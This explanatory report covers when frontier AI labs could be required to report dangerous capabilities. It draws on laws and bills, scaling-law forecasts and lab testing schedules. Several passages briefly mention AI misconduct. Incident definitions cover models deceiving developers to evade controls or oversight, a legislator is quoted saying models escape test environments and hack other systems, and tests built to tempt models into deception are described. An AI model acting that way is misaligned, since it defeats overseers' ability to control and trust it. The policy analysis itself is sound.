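# When during training AI labs should be required to report emerging capabilities

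## What could a lab be required to report, and at what moments?

Frontier AI models are the largest and most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The few companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are known as labs. Training takes months, during which a model gains abilities that nobody programmed into it. A few of these, such as breaking into computer systems or guiding a novice towards a biological weapon, matter to governments well before the public can use the model. While the model is still in the lab, usually only the lab can know what it can do. Several jurisdictions have begun to require labs to report, and anyone drafting such a rule has to decide when labs must do so. A report made before training can contain little more than a plan, while waiting until release allows for detailed test results but risks the model causing harm before the report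 arrives.

In this debate, a capability is something a model can do with skilled prompting and suitable tools, whether or not it does so unasked. A model that refuses to write malware may still be able to write it, and someone who stole a copy of the model could train it to stop refusing. An emerging capability is one that the model acquires, or that someone first detects, while the lab is still developing the model.

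### From a planned run to a released model

Before training begins, the lab decides how large the model will be, what data it will learn from, and how many chips the run will need and for how long. A large run occupies a data centre for months, so the lab knows the run's approximate size well before it starts.

Pre-training comes next and usually lasts longest. The model processes huge amounts of text, code and other data, split into small pieces called tokens, and predicts each next token. After every batch, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights to improve its predictions. The weights are the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The model learns some chemistry and network security without being taught either subject separately, because knowing them helps it predict text about them.

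The lab saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model, at intervals during training. Checkpoints protect against hardware failures, and testers can examine them while the run continues. A checkpoint from pre-training is hard to test because it continues text and does not reliably follow instructions. Testers therefore have to work on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or extra training to bring out the most a model can do. Weak elicitation can make a capable model look harmless, which is one reason to treat mid-run results with care.

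Post-training turns the raw model into an assistant or an agent. Staff train it on examples of good answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the algorithm reinforces the behavior that scored well. The lab also trains the model to refuse certain requests. Post-training can add considerable skill, particularly at long tasks such as programming, so a dangerous capability may first appear after pre-training.

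Next comes internal use, by the lab's own staff or systems, which can go on for weeks or months before outsiders get access. Release means giving people outside the lab access to the model; laws call this deployment or placing on the market. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, and excludes access whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Under that definition, a lab could give its model to outside testers and use it internally for six months without having deployed it.

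Real development is messier than this sequence. Labs make several models from one pre-trained base and resume post-training after release, so it can be hard to say what day a given model "started."

Laws also need a way to identify the training runs that matter, and most use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of weights by the number of training tokens, then by six. A model with one trillion weights trained on ten trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A lab can calculate this figure in advance and an auditor can check it afterwards, but it is a poor guide to whether a model has any particular ability.

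Whether a lab reaches a compute threshold can depend on which stages of training the law counts. The FRONTIER Act counts the original run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification. A lab that uses 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training and 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning would cross the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ halfway through reinforcement learning, but would never reach it if only pre-training counted.

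### An illustrative run

Dates make the differences between reporting rules easier to see. The run below is illustrative. No lab carried it out, and the numbers are round for the sake of the arithmetic. The lab spends 10²⁷ FLOP on pre-training at a constant rate over 100 days, which comes to 10²⁵ a day. (Post-training would add to the total; the example leaves that out.)

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
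| 0 | Pre-training begins |
| 1 | Training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 10 | Training compute passes 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 100 | Pre-training ends at 10²⁷ FLOP; post-training begins |
| 110 | A dangerous cyber capability first becomes measurable |
| 120 | The lab tests for that capability and finds it |
| 160 | Post-training ends; internal use begins |
| 220 | Release |

The run passes 10²⁶ FLOP with nine tenths of pre-training still to go, 100 days before anyone could have measured the cyber capability. The capability can be measured from day 110, but the lab does not know about it for ten days because nobody has tested for it.

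### Who the laws and bills cover

The European Union's AI Act has the lowest compute threshold. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for lab staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), its safety requirements bind every frontier company that has used at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed a Code of Practice that spells out how to comply. Meta declined and has to show compliance by other means. The European Commission can enforce the requirements from August 2026. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so how far the Act applies before release is open to argument.

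California's SB 53 is also in force. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) records that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. According to Kodama and Chen, the law applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with 10²⁶ FLOP or more, and it has a stricter tier for those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A lab can therefore fall under the law when it starts training, long before it has a model to release.

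New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* points out. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the trade publication The Paypers reported in November 2026. Illinois is the third state with a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Illinois law, SB 315, dates from July 2026 and also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster says the law's audit requirement applies to large frontier developers.

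Congress has enacted nothing comparable, though two House bills from the summer of 2026 would each create federal reporting duties. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced one of them, H.R. 9477, on 25 June. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), contains no compute figure. It would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days after enactment to set "capability or other thresholds" and to designate the models and developers that meet them. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) shows that the bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act* lists no votes and two Democratic cosponsors, who joined in August.

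The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would apply to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also has two higher tiers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. Because of the spending test, a young lab that takes in $100 million a year and spends $2 billion on training would count as large under this bill, while California's revenue test would leave it in the lighter tier.

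Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill with four colleagues on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action after its referral to two committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September but none had reached the House floor. The July text may already be out of date. According to a release carried by Targeted News Service, Trahan published a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text to follow.

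The same day, sponsors of a third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, released an outline of the bill, which they had yet to introduce. In her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. By contrast, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on frontier transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the target. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

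### Planned runs, capabilities and incidents

People use "reporting" for at least three different things. First, a lab can report that it plans a large training run. It might give the run's size, dates and security measures, and the capabilities it expects the model to have. The lab can't report the model's actual capabilities at this point because it hasn't trained the model yet.

A capability report contains the finding that the model can do something dangerous, whether or not anything has gone wrong. In the illustrative run, the lab could write one after the test on day 120.

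An incident report covers an event. The FRONTIER Act defines a "critical safety incident" as unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of the model, or a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. California's list is similar. The lab's finding on day 120 doesn't fit either list. If a thief had copied the weights on day 130, that would have been an incident under the FRONTIER Act.

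Despite its title, the AI Incident Reporting Act would require reports of capabilities as well as incidents. Its list of "reportable activity" includes attempts by a model to evade oversight, thefts of weights, and capabilities that could materially assist cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It also includes near misses, where only luck or a third party prevented serious harm.

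The line between a capability and an incident is hard to draw in tests. Suppose testers build a scenario to tempt a model into deceiving them, and it does. California's law and the FRONTIER Act both exclude such behaviour from their definitions of an incident. Moran's bill does too, provided that the model is not in production use and the behaviour does not indicate how it would act once deployed. This exception covers only misbehaviour. The bill's clauses on cyber and weapons capabilities have no equivalent, and could hardly have one, since capabilities are usually found through deliberate tests.

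The state laws centre on safety frameworks, which are labs' published accounts of how they will assess and manage severe risks, including the capability thresholds at which they will act. A framework applies to all of a lab's frontier models and does not show whether any one of them has crossed a threshold.

A duty to report also differs from a licensing rule, because the lab can carry on without waiting for the government's approval. Some arrangements fall in between, such as a notice followed by a compulsory wait, or a power to intervene once a report arrives. The FRONTIER Act resembles a licensing rule in that a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement covers the company's name, addresses, owners and contact people, and filing it involves a fee but no safety test. Nor is it a notice of a planned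 training run, since it doesn't mention any particular run.

The same bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, internal use or deployment of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Labs would still not need approval in advance, but they would know that a candid report might give the Secretary grounds for a suspension.

Reports could be public or confidential. Publication lets customers, researchers and rivals check a lab's claims, but a detailed account of a model's hacking skill could also help people who want to steal or misuse it. Confidential reporting avoids that risk but leaves the public dependent on the official who receives the report. The FRONTIER Act uses both approaches. It calls for a published report on each new model by the time of deployment and provides a confidential channel for incidents and for risks from internal use. Moran's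 bill exempts reports from public-records requests. Its safe harbour would also bar courts and regulators from using a report against the lab that made it, except to respond to the danger or enforce the reporting duty itself.

### Five triggers and three tests

A trigger is an event that requires a lab to report or to test. The reporting clock is the time the lab then has to submit its report, which ranges from 24 hours to 15 days in the laws and bills above, depending on the event. In the illustrative run, the five possible triggers occur as follows.

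- **Start:** the lab plans or begins a run above a certain size. This is day 0, or earlier if the law wants notice in advance.
- **Scheduled point:** the run reaches a compute level, the end of a stage or a date in the calendar. A rule tied to 10²⁶ FLOP would apply on day 10, and one tied to the end of pre-training on day 100.
- **Discovery:** the lab learns that the model has a dangerous capability, on day 120.
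- **Internal use:** staff or internal systems begin to use the model, on day 160.
- **Release:** outsiders get access, on day 220.

The date of discovery depends on what people in the lab knew, whereas an inspector could date the other four moments from computing logs and access records. Moran's bill gives a developer seven days to report from when it "knows, or reasonably believes" that something reportable has occurred, so a finding on day 120 would have to be reported by day 127.

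The choice of trigger depends on how much warning a report gives, how the rule affects the lab's behaviour, and how much anyone knows at that moment.

A report's lead time, the time between the report and the moment when the capability could cause harm, depends on the kind of harm. Customers can misuse a model only once it is released. If the lab reports immediately, a report at the start of training gives 220 days of warning, one at discovery gives 100 and one at internal use gives 60. If the worry is what the model might do inside the lab's own systems, those figures fall to 160, 40 and zero, and a report at release comes 60 days late. Theft of the weights, or an escape during testing, could do damage as soon as the capability exists, so even a report at discovery, on day 120, may be too late. Escapes are no longer hypothetical. When Jacobs's office announced the SAFE AI Act, Jacobs complained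 that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

If the duty to report begins only at discovery, a lab can delay its report by delaying its test. Had the lab in this run tested on day 150 instead of day 120, its report would have been due 30 days later, and had it never tested, it might never have owed one. Requiring a test at the end of pre-training would remove that choice, although in this run the test would have come ten days too early to find anything. A lab also has a reason not to look closely if it expects a report to bring an enforcement order or press coverage, and a safe harbour weakens that reason.

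The lab gains information as the run goes on, but lead time shrinks. By day 120 the lab has a test result, while on day 0 it has a compute budget, a list of data and a forecast of the finished model's capabilities. How useful a report is at the start therefore depends heavily on how accurate such forecasts are.

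## How well can a model's capabilities be predicted before and during training?

Before training begins, a lab can forecast very accurately how well the finished model will predict text. This is measured during pre-training by the loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is expressed in units called nats, and lower is better. It falls so smoothly as training compute increases that a lab can fit a formula to the results from a few small models and use it to predict the loss of a much larger one. But the loss itself is of little use to governments, which want to know whether the model will be able to do things like break into a power company's network, and that is much harder to predict.

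### Extrapolating the loss

Researchers call such a formula a scaling law. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a typical one:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the training compute and L(C) is the final loss. The constant c is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict every next word of a text with certainty. The other term, aC^b, is the loss that more compute can remove. Because b is negative, this term shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in compute. Staff train several small models, find the values of a, b and c that best fit the results, and then use the formula to predict the final loss of the planned run from its compute.

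OpenAI did not publish its constants, so the numbers below are invented. In this example, a lab trains three small models and gets the losses in the first three rows. The last four rows are the forecast.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss (nats) | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 2.50 | |
| 10²² | 2.30 | 0.20 |
| 10²³ | 2.14 | 0.16 |
| 10²⁴ | 2.01 | 0.13 |
| 10²⁵ | 1.91 | 0.10 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.83 | 0.08 |
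| 10²⁷ | 1.76 | 0.07 |

The second drop is 0.8 times the first. If every later drop is 0.8 times the one before, the loss will reach 1.76 at 10²⁷ FLOP, the size of the full run, and eventually level off at 1.50. (In symbols, L(C) ≈ 108 × C^−0.0969 + 1.50.) The three small models together use about 0.01% of the compute of the large one.

An extrapolation this long magnifies small errors. If the third model had come out at 2.15 instead of 2.14, the same arithmetic would have given 1.84 for the full run. More small runs, or larger ones, would narrow the margin of error.

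A loss of 1.76 means that the model gives the right next token a probability of about 17% on (geometric) average, against 12% for the largest of the three small models. These averages provide almost no information about particular skills. Suppose one token in a million depends on knowing how to exploit one kind of software flaw, and the model's probability on those tokens rises from 10% to 90%. The average loss falls by about 0.000002 nats, far too little to see on a chart. The loss is predictable because it averages over an enormous number of token predictions, but that averaging also hides changes in rare skills.

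### GPT-4 and its smaller predecessors

OpenAI tried to forecast both the loss and a practical skill for GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Staff predicted the loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They made the forecast shortly after the run began, without looking at partial results, and it was very close to the loss they measured on internal code kept out of the training data.

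OpenAI predicted GPT-4's programming ability on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. A model's pass rate is the share of its attempts that produce working code. OpenAI fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. On a logarithmic scale, an improvement from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as one from 10% to 100%, so progress is visible while success is still rare. Staff set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered their predictions before training ended. GPT-4's results matched the predictions well, except on the easiest group, where it did worse than expected.

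The method works only on problems that every small model solves at least once in a large number of attempts, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The exclusion of the hardest problems matters for reporting because a lab that wants to forecast a dangerous capability will often have small models that never succeed at it. OpenAI wrote that some capabilities remained hard to predict, such as performance on a reasoning task where its earlier models had got worse as they grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. It said that it planned to register forecasts of various capabilities before future large runs, and hoped that this would become a common goal in the field.

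### Do abilities appear abruptly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. (In the reporting debate, an "emerging capability" can also be one that arrives gradually.) Scores for an emergent ability stay near chance over several orders of magnitude of compute and then rise sharply. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models could hardly add or subtract three-digit numbers until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Four- and five-digit sums required about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

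One of their cases, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, shows how such a pattern can mislead experts. On this test, called Word in Context, GPT-3 did no better than chance even when trained with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be at fault. Google later trained PaLM, which had the same broad design but used about eight times the compute, and it did better than chance.

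*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many sudden jumps in measured capability come from the scoring rule. Suppose a task has 20 independent steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake fails the whole task. The model then completes the task with probability p²⁰.

| Success on each step | Success on all 20 steps |
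|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 85% | 4% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

When a model's success rate on each step of a long task improves steadily, a tester who records only completed tasks sees almost none and then a sudden jump. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. If the model has an 80% chance of succeeding at each of 20 independent steps, a lab that runs the task 50 times has a better than even chance of seeing no successes, and may conclude that the model can't do the task.

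Schaeffer and colleagues used GPT-3's answers to arithmetic problems to test whether sudden jumps in ability come from the way answers are scored. When they gave the same answers credit for each correct digit, the jump became a smooth rise. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but used many more problems, even the small models did slightly better than chance. They also examined the claimed jumps on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that over 92% of them appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

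This explanation has limits. Steps in a real task are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that notices and fixes its mistakes will succeed more often than p²⁰, while one that lacks a single essential skill will fail every time, however good it is at the other nineteen steps. Wei and colleagues noticed that the loss on several tasks improved before the score did, but they could not use this to predict when the score would rise. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues still found jumps on two standard multiple-choice tests after they switched to a continuous score. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), training runs that differ only in their random starting point can split into two groups, one with the ability and one without.

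Whichever side of this dispute is right, a lab that has to report should score the separate steps of a dangerous task, because these may improve measurably while the whole task is still out of reach. But an attacker has to complete the whole task, and the success rate on the whole task can rise from negligible to worrying when the steps improve only modestly.

### Predicting scores on particular tasks

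Several research groups have tried to predict task performance directly. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) compared the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths and programming, without training any new models. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, so a single number for general ability accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and three numbers accounted for about 97%. The paper then fitted an S-shaped curve that converts these three numbers into a score on a harder task.

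To check the method, they fitted the curves to the 47 models with the least training compute and predicted the results of the other 30. On tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent, these predictions were much more accurate than predictions based on compute. In a separate check on agent tasks, which require many actions in a row, a curve fitted to much weaker models accurately predicted GPT-4's score. Forecasts they registered in May 2024 also held for later models.

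In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) measured the errors of a simplified version of the method. They ordered 38 models by release date and repeatedly predicted the later models' scores from the earlier ones. The typical error on six benchmarks was about 7 percentage points using the single number for general ability, 10 using training compute and 15 using release date. But measuring general ability requires running the standard tests on the model, which doesn't exist on day 0. The lab would have to estimate that number from its previous models, which adds another error.

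Snell and colleagues studied tasks on which current models score no better than chance. They trained small models a little further on examples of each task, which is called fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model shows the ability at a weaker stage than one that has only seen a few examples in its prompt, and the more examples it trains on, the earlier the ability appears. The researchers varied the number of examples and extended the pattern back towards almost none to estimate the pre-training loss at which an ordinary model would acquire the ability. On four benchmarks their estimates were within 0.1 nats of the true value, often much closer. In some cases they predicted the jump in performance from models trained with a quarter of the necessary compute.

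That is impressive, but an error of 0.1 nats can correspond to a large difference in compute. On the invented curve above, the loss falls by only 0.07 between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP, so an error of 0.1 nats would span more than the last nine tenths of pre-training. The models in the experiment were much smaller, and at that scale 0.1 nats corresponds to a smaller difference in compute. The method also needs training examples of the task. To predict whether a model could help build a biological weapon, the lab would have to collect a dangerous dataset and train models on it.

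*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) is the most direct criticism of attempts to predict capabilities. Downstream tasks are the ones people use a model for, as opposed to predicting text. The paper re-examined 46 of them from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved along a clean trend as the loss fell. On the rest, scores got worse with scale, went up and down, jumped, or were too noisy or showed too little trend to extrapolate. Small changes in the experiment could alter the pattern. On a test of common sense, performance rose and fell in one laboratory's results and followed a clean curve in another's, partly because the laboratories offered different numbers of answer choices.

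Later work found capabilities more predictable under certain conditions. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) plotted task performance against loss and found that models of different sizes, trained with different ways of stretching limited data, all fell on a single curve. For hard tasks such as programming, however, it measured the probability the model gave to the correct answer, because accuracy at that scale was close to chance. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review, cites evidence that loss corresponds to capability as long as the training data stay the same. Labs regularly change their data between model generations, partly to make models better at programming, so a forecast for a new frontier model often doesn't meet this condition.

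A model's capabilities are easier to predict once training is under way. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict a model's later scores from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error across 66 tasks was 2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for conventional S-shaped scaling laws. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) tracks substitute measures that change more smoothly than the scores. On an open model with 7 billion weights, the researchers could extrapolate these measures to about four times the pre-training compute used up to that point.

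Asking a chatbot for a forecast cannot yet replace other forecasting methods. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), leading language models that saw one run at a time forecast no better across the data sources than assuming that the latest score would stay the same. When a curve was flat, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 predicted further gains in more than 80% of their answers.

Signals inside a model may eventually give an earlier warning than test scores. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) studies a simple skill, copying a repeated sequence, in small open models. In every model family the researchers examined, an internal mechanism that attends to the previous token formed before the skill appeared. In one family the mechanism was present after 8 billion training tokens and the skill after 12 billion; in another, the mechanism was present after 1 billion and the skill after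 21 billion. The length of the warning therefore varied widely, and nobody knows what the corresponding mechanism for hacking would look like.

### Forecasting reinforcement learning

All of these methods concern pre-training or the finished models that result from it. Researchers have only recently developed scaling laws for reinforcement learning, which adds much of a model's skill at long tasks. Labs also use far more compute for reinforcement learning than before. OpenAI used over ten times as much for its reasoning model o3 as for its predecessor, o1, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025).

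Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one AI chip) on a systematic study of the subject. They describe progress with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the share of problems that the model solves after an amount C of reinforcement learning. It starts at R₀ and approaches a ceiling A. C_mid is the amount at which the model has made half its total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. For example, a hypothetical model that starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60%, and reaches the midpoint after 10,000 GPU-hours would solve 40% of the problems at that point. With B equal to 1, it would solve 53% after 50,000 GPU-hours and 56% after 100,000.

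In their largest test, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and continued the run to 100,000. The results followed the forecast closely. With a larger model, they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours, and the forecast held up to 45,000. When they repeated one run three times, the estimated ceiling varied by about 2 percentage points either way.

This is good evidence that a lab can forecast a stable run two or three times as far as it has already gone. It is weaker evidence about dangerous capabilities, because the problems were mostly maths, the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, and the researchers left agentic training to future work. Different methods had different ceilings, and changing the numerical precision of one part of the model raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. A lab that improves its method halfway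 through would therefore have to start its forecast again.

The ceiling on a model's score is hardest to estimate early in a reinforcement learning run, when a forecast would be most useful. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that most of its runs ended before the curve began to flatten, so the researchers fitted a simpler law in which each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds the same amount to the score. They also found that lower pre-training loss was strongly linked to better performance after reinforcement learning. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the S-shaped curve and the simpler law fitted the available data about equally well but gave different forecasts beyond it. Which forecast was better depended on the run and the benchmark. The average over five benchmarks was smoother than some of the individual results, so a good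 fit to the average did not guarantee a good forecast for any one benchmark.

### Trends and thresholds in cyber, AI research and biology

The last finding is an example of a more general problem. A forecast can predict a model's score fairly well but still be a poor guide to whether, or when, the model will cross a capability threshold, which is what a reporting rule usually depends on. Suppose a lab expects a score of 60% on a cyber test, with a typical error of 10 points, and errors follow a bell curve. If the threshold is 70%, the chance of crossing it is about 16%. If the threshold is 62%, the chance is about 42%, so the forecast gives the lab little indication of whether the model will cross it.

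Ten points is a realistic error for this kind of work. Pimpale and colleagues also compared six ways of predicting the scores of the best models of their time, and the most accurate had a typical error of about 8 points. For their forecasts, they used a method that had an error of 9.5 points and needed only public data. They used release date to estimate a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on rival answers, and then used that rating to estimate the benchmark score. In early 2025 they predicted that by January 2026 models would solve 55% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, with simple tools, and 66% with the best tools available. On RE-Bench, which tests research engineering in machine learning, they forecast a score of 0.73, where 1 matches an expert's reference solution.

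The elicitation method can easily make a bigger difference than the statistical error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in a software repair benchmark with simple tools, and 62% with the best publicly known set-up. These forecasts also rely on release dates, so they concern the best model in the world at a given time, and a lab can't use them to work out what its own partly trained model will do.

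Cyber capabilities have recently grown faster than forecast. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that models can complete. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a November 2025 estimate that this time doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 AISI had revised the figure to 4.7 months. Two models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends. In April 2026 they showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had observed.

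AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could complete tasks of 16 minutes with 80% reliability. Reaching a threshold of eight hours would take about five doublings, or roughly 39 months at the November rate and 23 months at the February rate. About seven months after Sonnet, Mythos Preview completed all six of the test tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours. Sonnet may not have been the best model at hacking when it was released, and six tasks are very few, but an official relying on either trend would still have expected more than a year of extra warning. AISI says its evidence does not show when AI will reach any particular threshold.

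Forecasts for AI research and software work are just as sensitive to their assumptions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes a similar measure for software tasks. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) modelled how the trend in this measure would change if spending on compute grew more slowly, as OpenAI's projections implied. In their model, AI systems would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than if the trend simply continued. The model assumes there will be no self-sustaining acceleration in which AI improves AI without more compute. AISI finds no slowdown in METR's data up to spring 2026, with the measure doubling about every four months.

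Forecasting is least developed for biology. The key quantity there is uplift, the extra help a person gets from the model compared with other sources, and measuring it takes experiments with human volunteers that can last months. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes using past experiments to forecast the uplift from new models, with different predictors for each field. For biology, these might be graduate-level exams and a measure of how reliably the model follows instructions, and for cyber, programming tests and exploit-writing exercises. Using separate predictors is sensible because general ability may not be a good guide to laboratory work. But the proposal comes with no record of past forecasts from which to judge the likely error.

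### What the lab could state on days 0, 50 and 110

On day 0, the lab in the illustrative run could state its planned compute with near certainty and its final pre-training loss, 1.76, with high confidence. If it has kept its data and methods close to those of its previous model, it could also forecast familiar benchmarks with moderate confidence, to within perhaps ten points. It could give only a low-confidence probability that the model would reach the cyber threshold, and it could not predict that the capability would become measurable on day 110. An upper estimate would be more useful than a best guess to a government that wants to prepare for the bad case. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the upper range of what models with a given amount of pre-training compute achieve, because post-training makes their results vary so much.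 If a run is larger than any before it, though, there are no models of similar compute from which to derive such an estimate.

By day 50 the lab has used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. On the invented curve the loss is now 1.78 and will fall only another 0.02, so the lab can correct its first forecast and be nearly certain of the new one. Pre-training will end after one more doubling of compute, which is well within the range over which researchers have made good forecasts. If the data stay the same, the lab could predict many of the model's scores at that point with fairly high confidence.

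A model's capabilities often depart from the trend set earlier in training. Many labs end pre-training with a stage called mid-training, which uses selected material such as maths and code. *ZGCM-1* (2026) briefly fine-tuned checkpoints of an open model and then tested them. The score on a maths benchmark rose from 36% to 74% between the start and the end of mid-training, though some of the difference arose because the last checkpoint had slightly more fine-tuning than the others. A forecast that extended the earlier curve would have missed most of that gain. *No Second Run* (2026) also compared checkpoints and found that the raw model's scores leave out much of what post-training can add. On day 50 the lab should therefore still have low confidence in its forecast of the finished model's hacking ability, only somewhat more than on day 0.

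On day 110 pre-training is over, so the lab can report the measured loss. It is also ten days into a sixty-day post-training stage. If reinforcement learning takes up the whole stage at a constant rate, the lab has done a sixth of it. Published forecasts extend to two to three times the compute already used, which for this lab means day 120 to day 130. The lab could predict with moderate confidence how the model will do by then on problems like those it is training on. If it can forecast only as far as twice the compute already used, it would have to wait until day 130 to forecast results for the end of the stage, on day 160.

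The lab would now learn more from a hacking test than from any of these curves. Even a positive result would show only the minimum to expect from the model later, because it is still improving. AISI received a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview which, in three of ten attempts, completed a simulated attack that no model had finished before. Until the lab runs its own test on day 120, any claim it makes about the model's hacking ability is a forecast.

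## What do labs test during training, and how far can the results be trusted?

The lab in the illustrative run tested for hacking ability on day 120. Real labs choose their own test dates under their published safety frameworks. Many of those frameworks came after the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training". They also agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

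The words "as appropriate" let each company decide whether to test during a training run. The same words qualify the statement that companies should give trusted parties, including their home governments, details that are too sensitive to publish. No signatory has to tell a government anything by a particular date. The commitments are voluntary, and a company that skips tests during a training run has not clearly broken them.

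### Compute intervals and what replaced them

The first frameworks tied tests to effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better training methods. If a new method trains an equally good model with half the compute, each unit of compute used with that method counts as two. Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, required tests after each fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. In December 2023, OpenAI set its interval at each twofold increase. In its May 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test after each sixfold increase or three months of progress in fine-tuning.

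Suppose the illustrative lab last tested a model of 6.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP and has not changed its methods since. With a fourfold interval, it would test on days 25 and 100. A twofold interval would add tests on about days 13 and 50, while a sixfold interval would leave only one test, on about day 38. All of these tests come before day 110, when the hacking ability becomes measurable. After a test on day 100, the lab might rely on the three-month rule and not test again until about day 190, a month after its staff started using the model.

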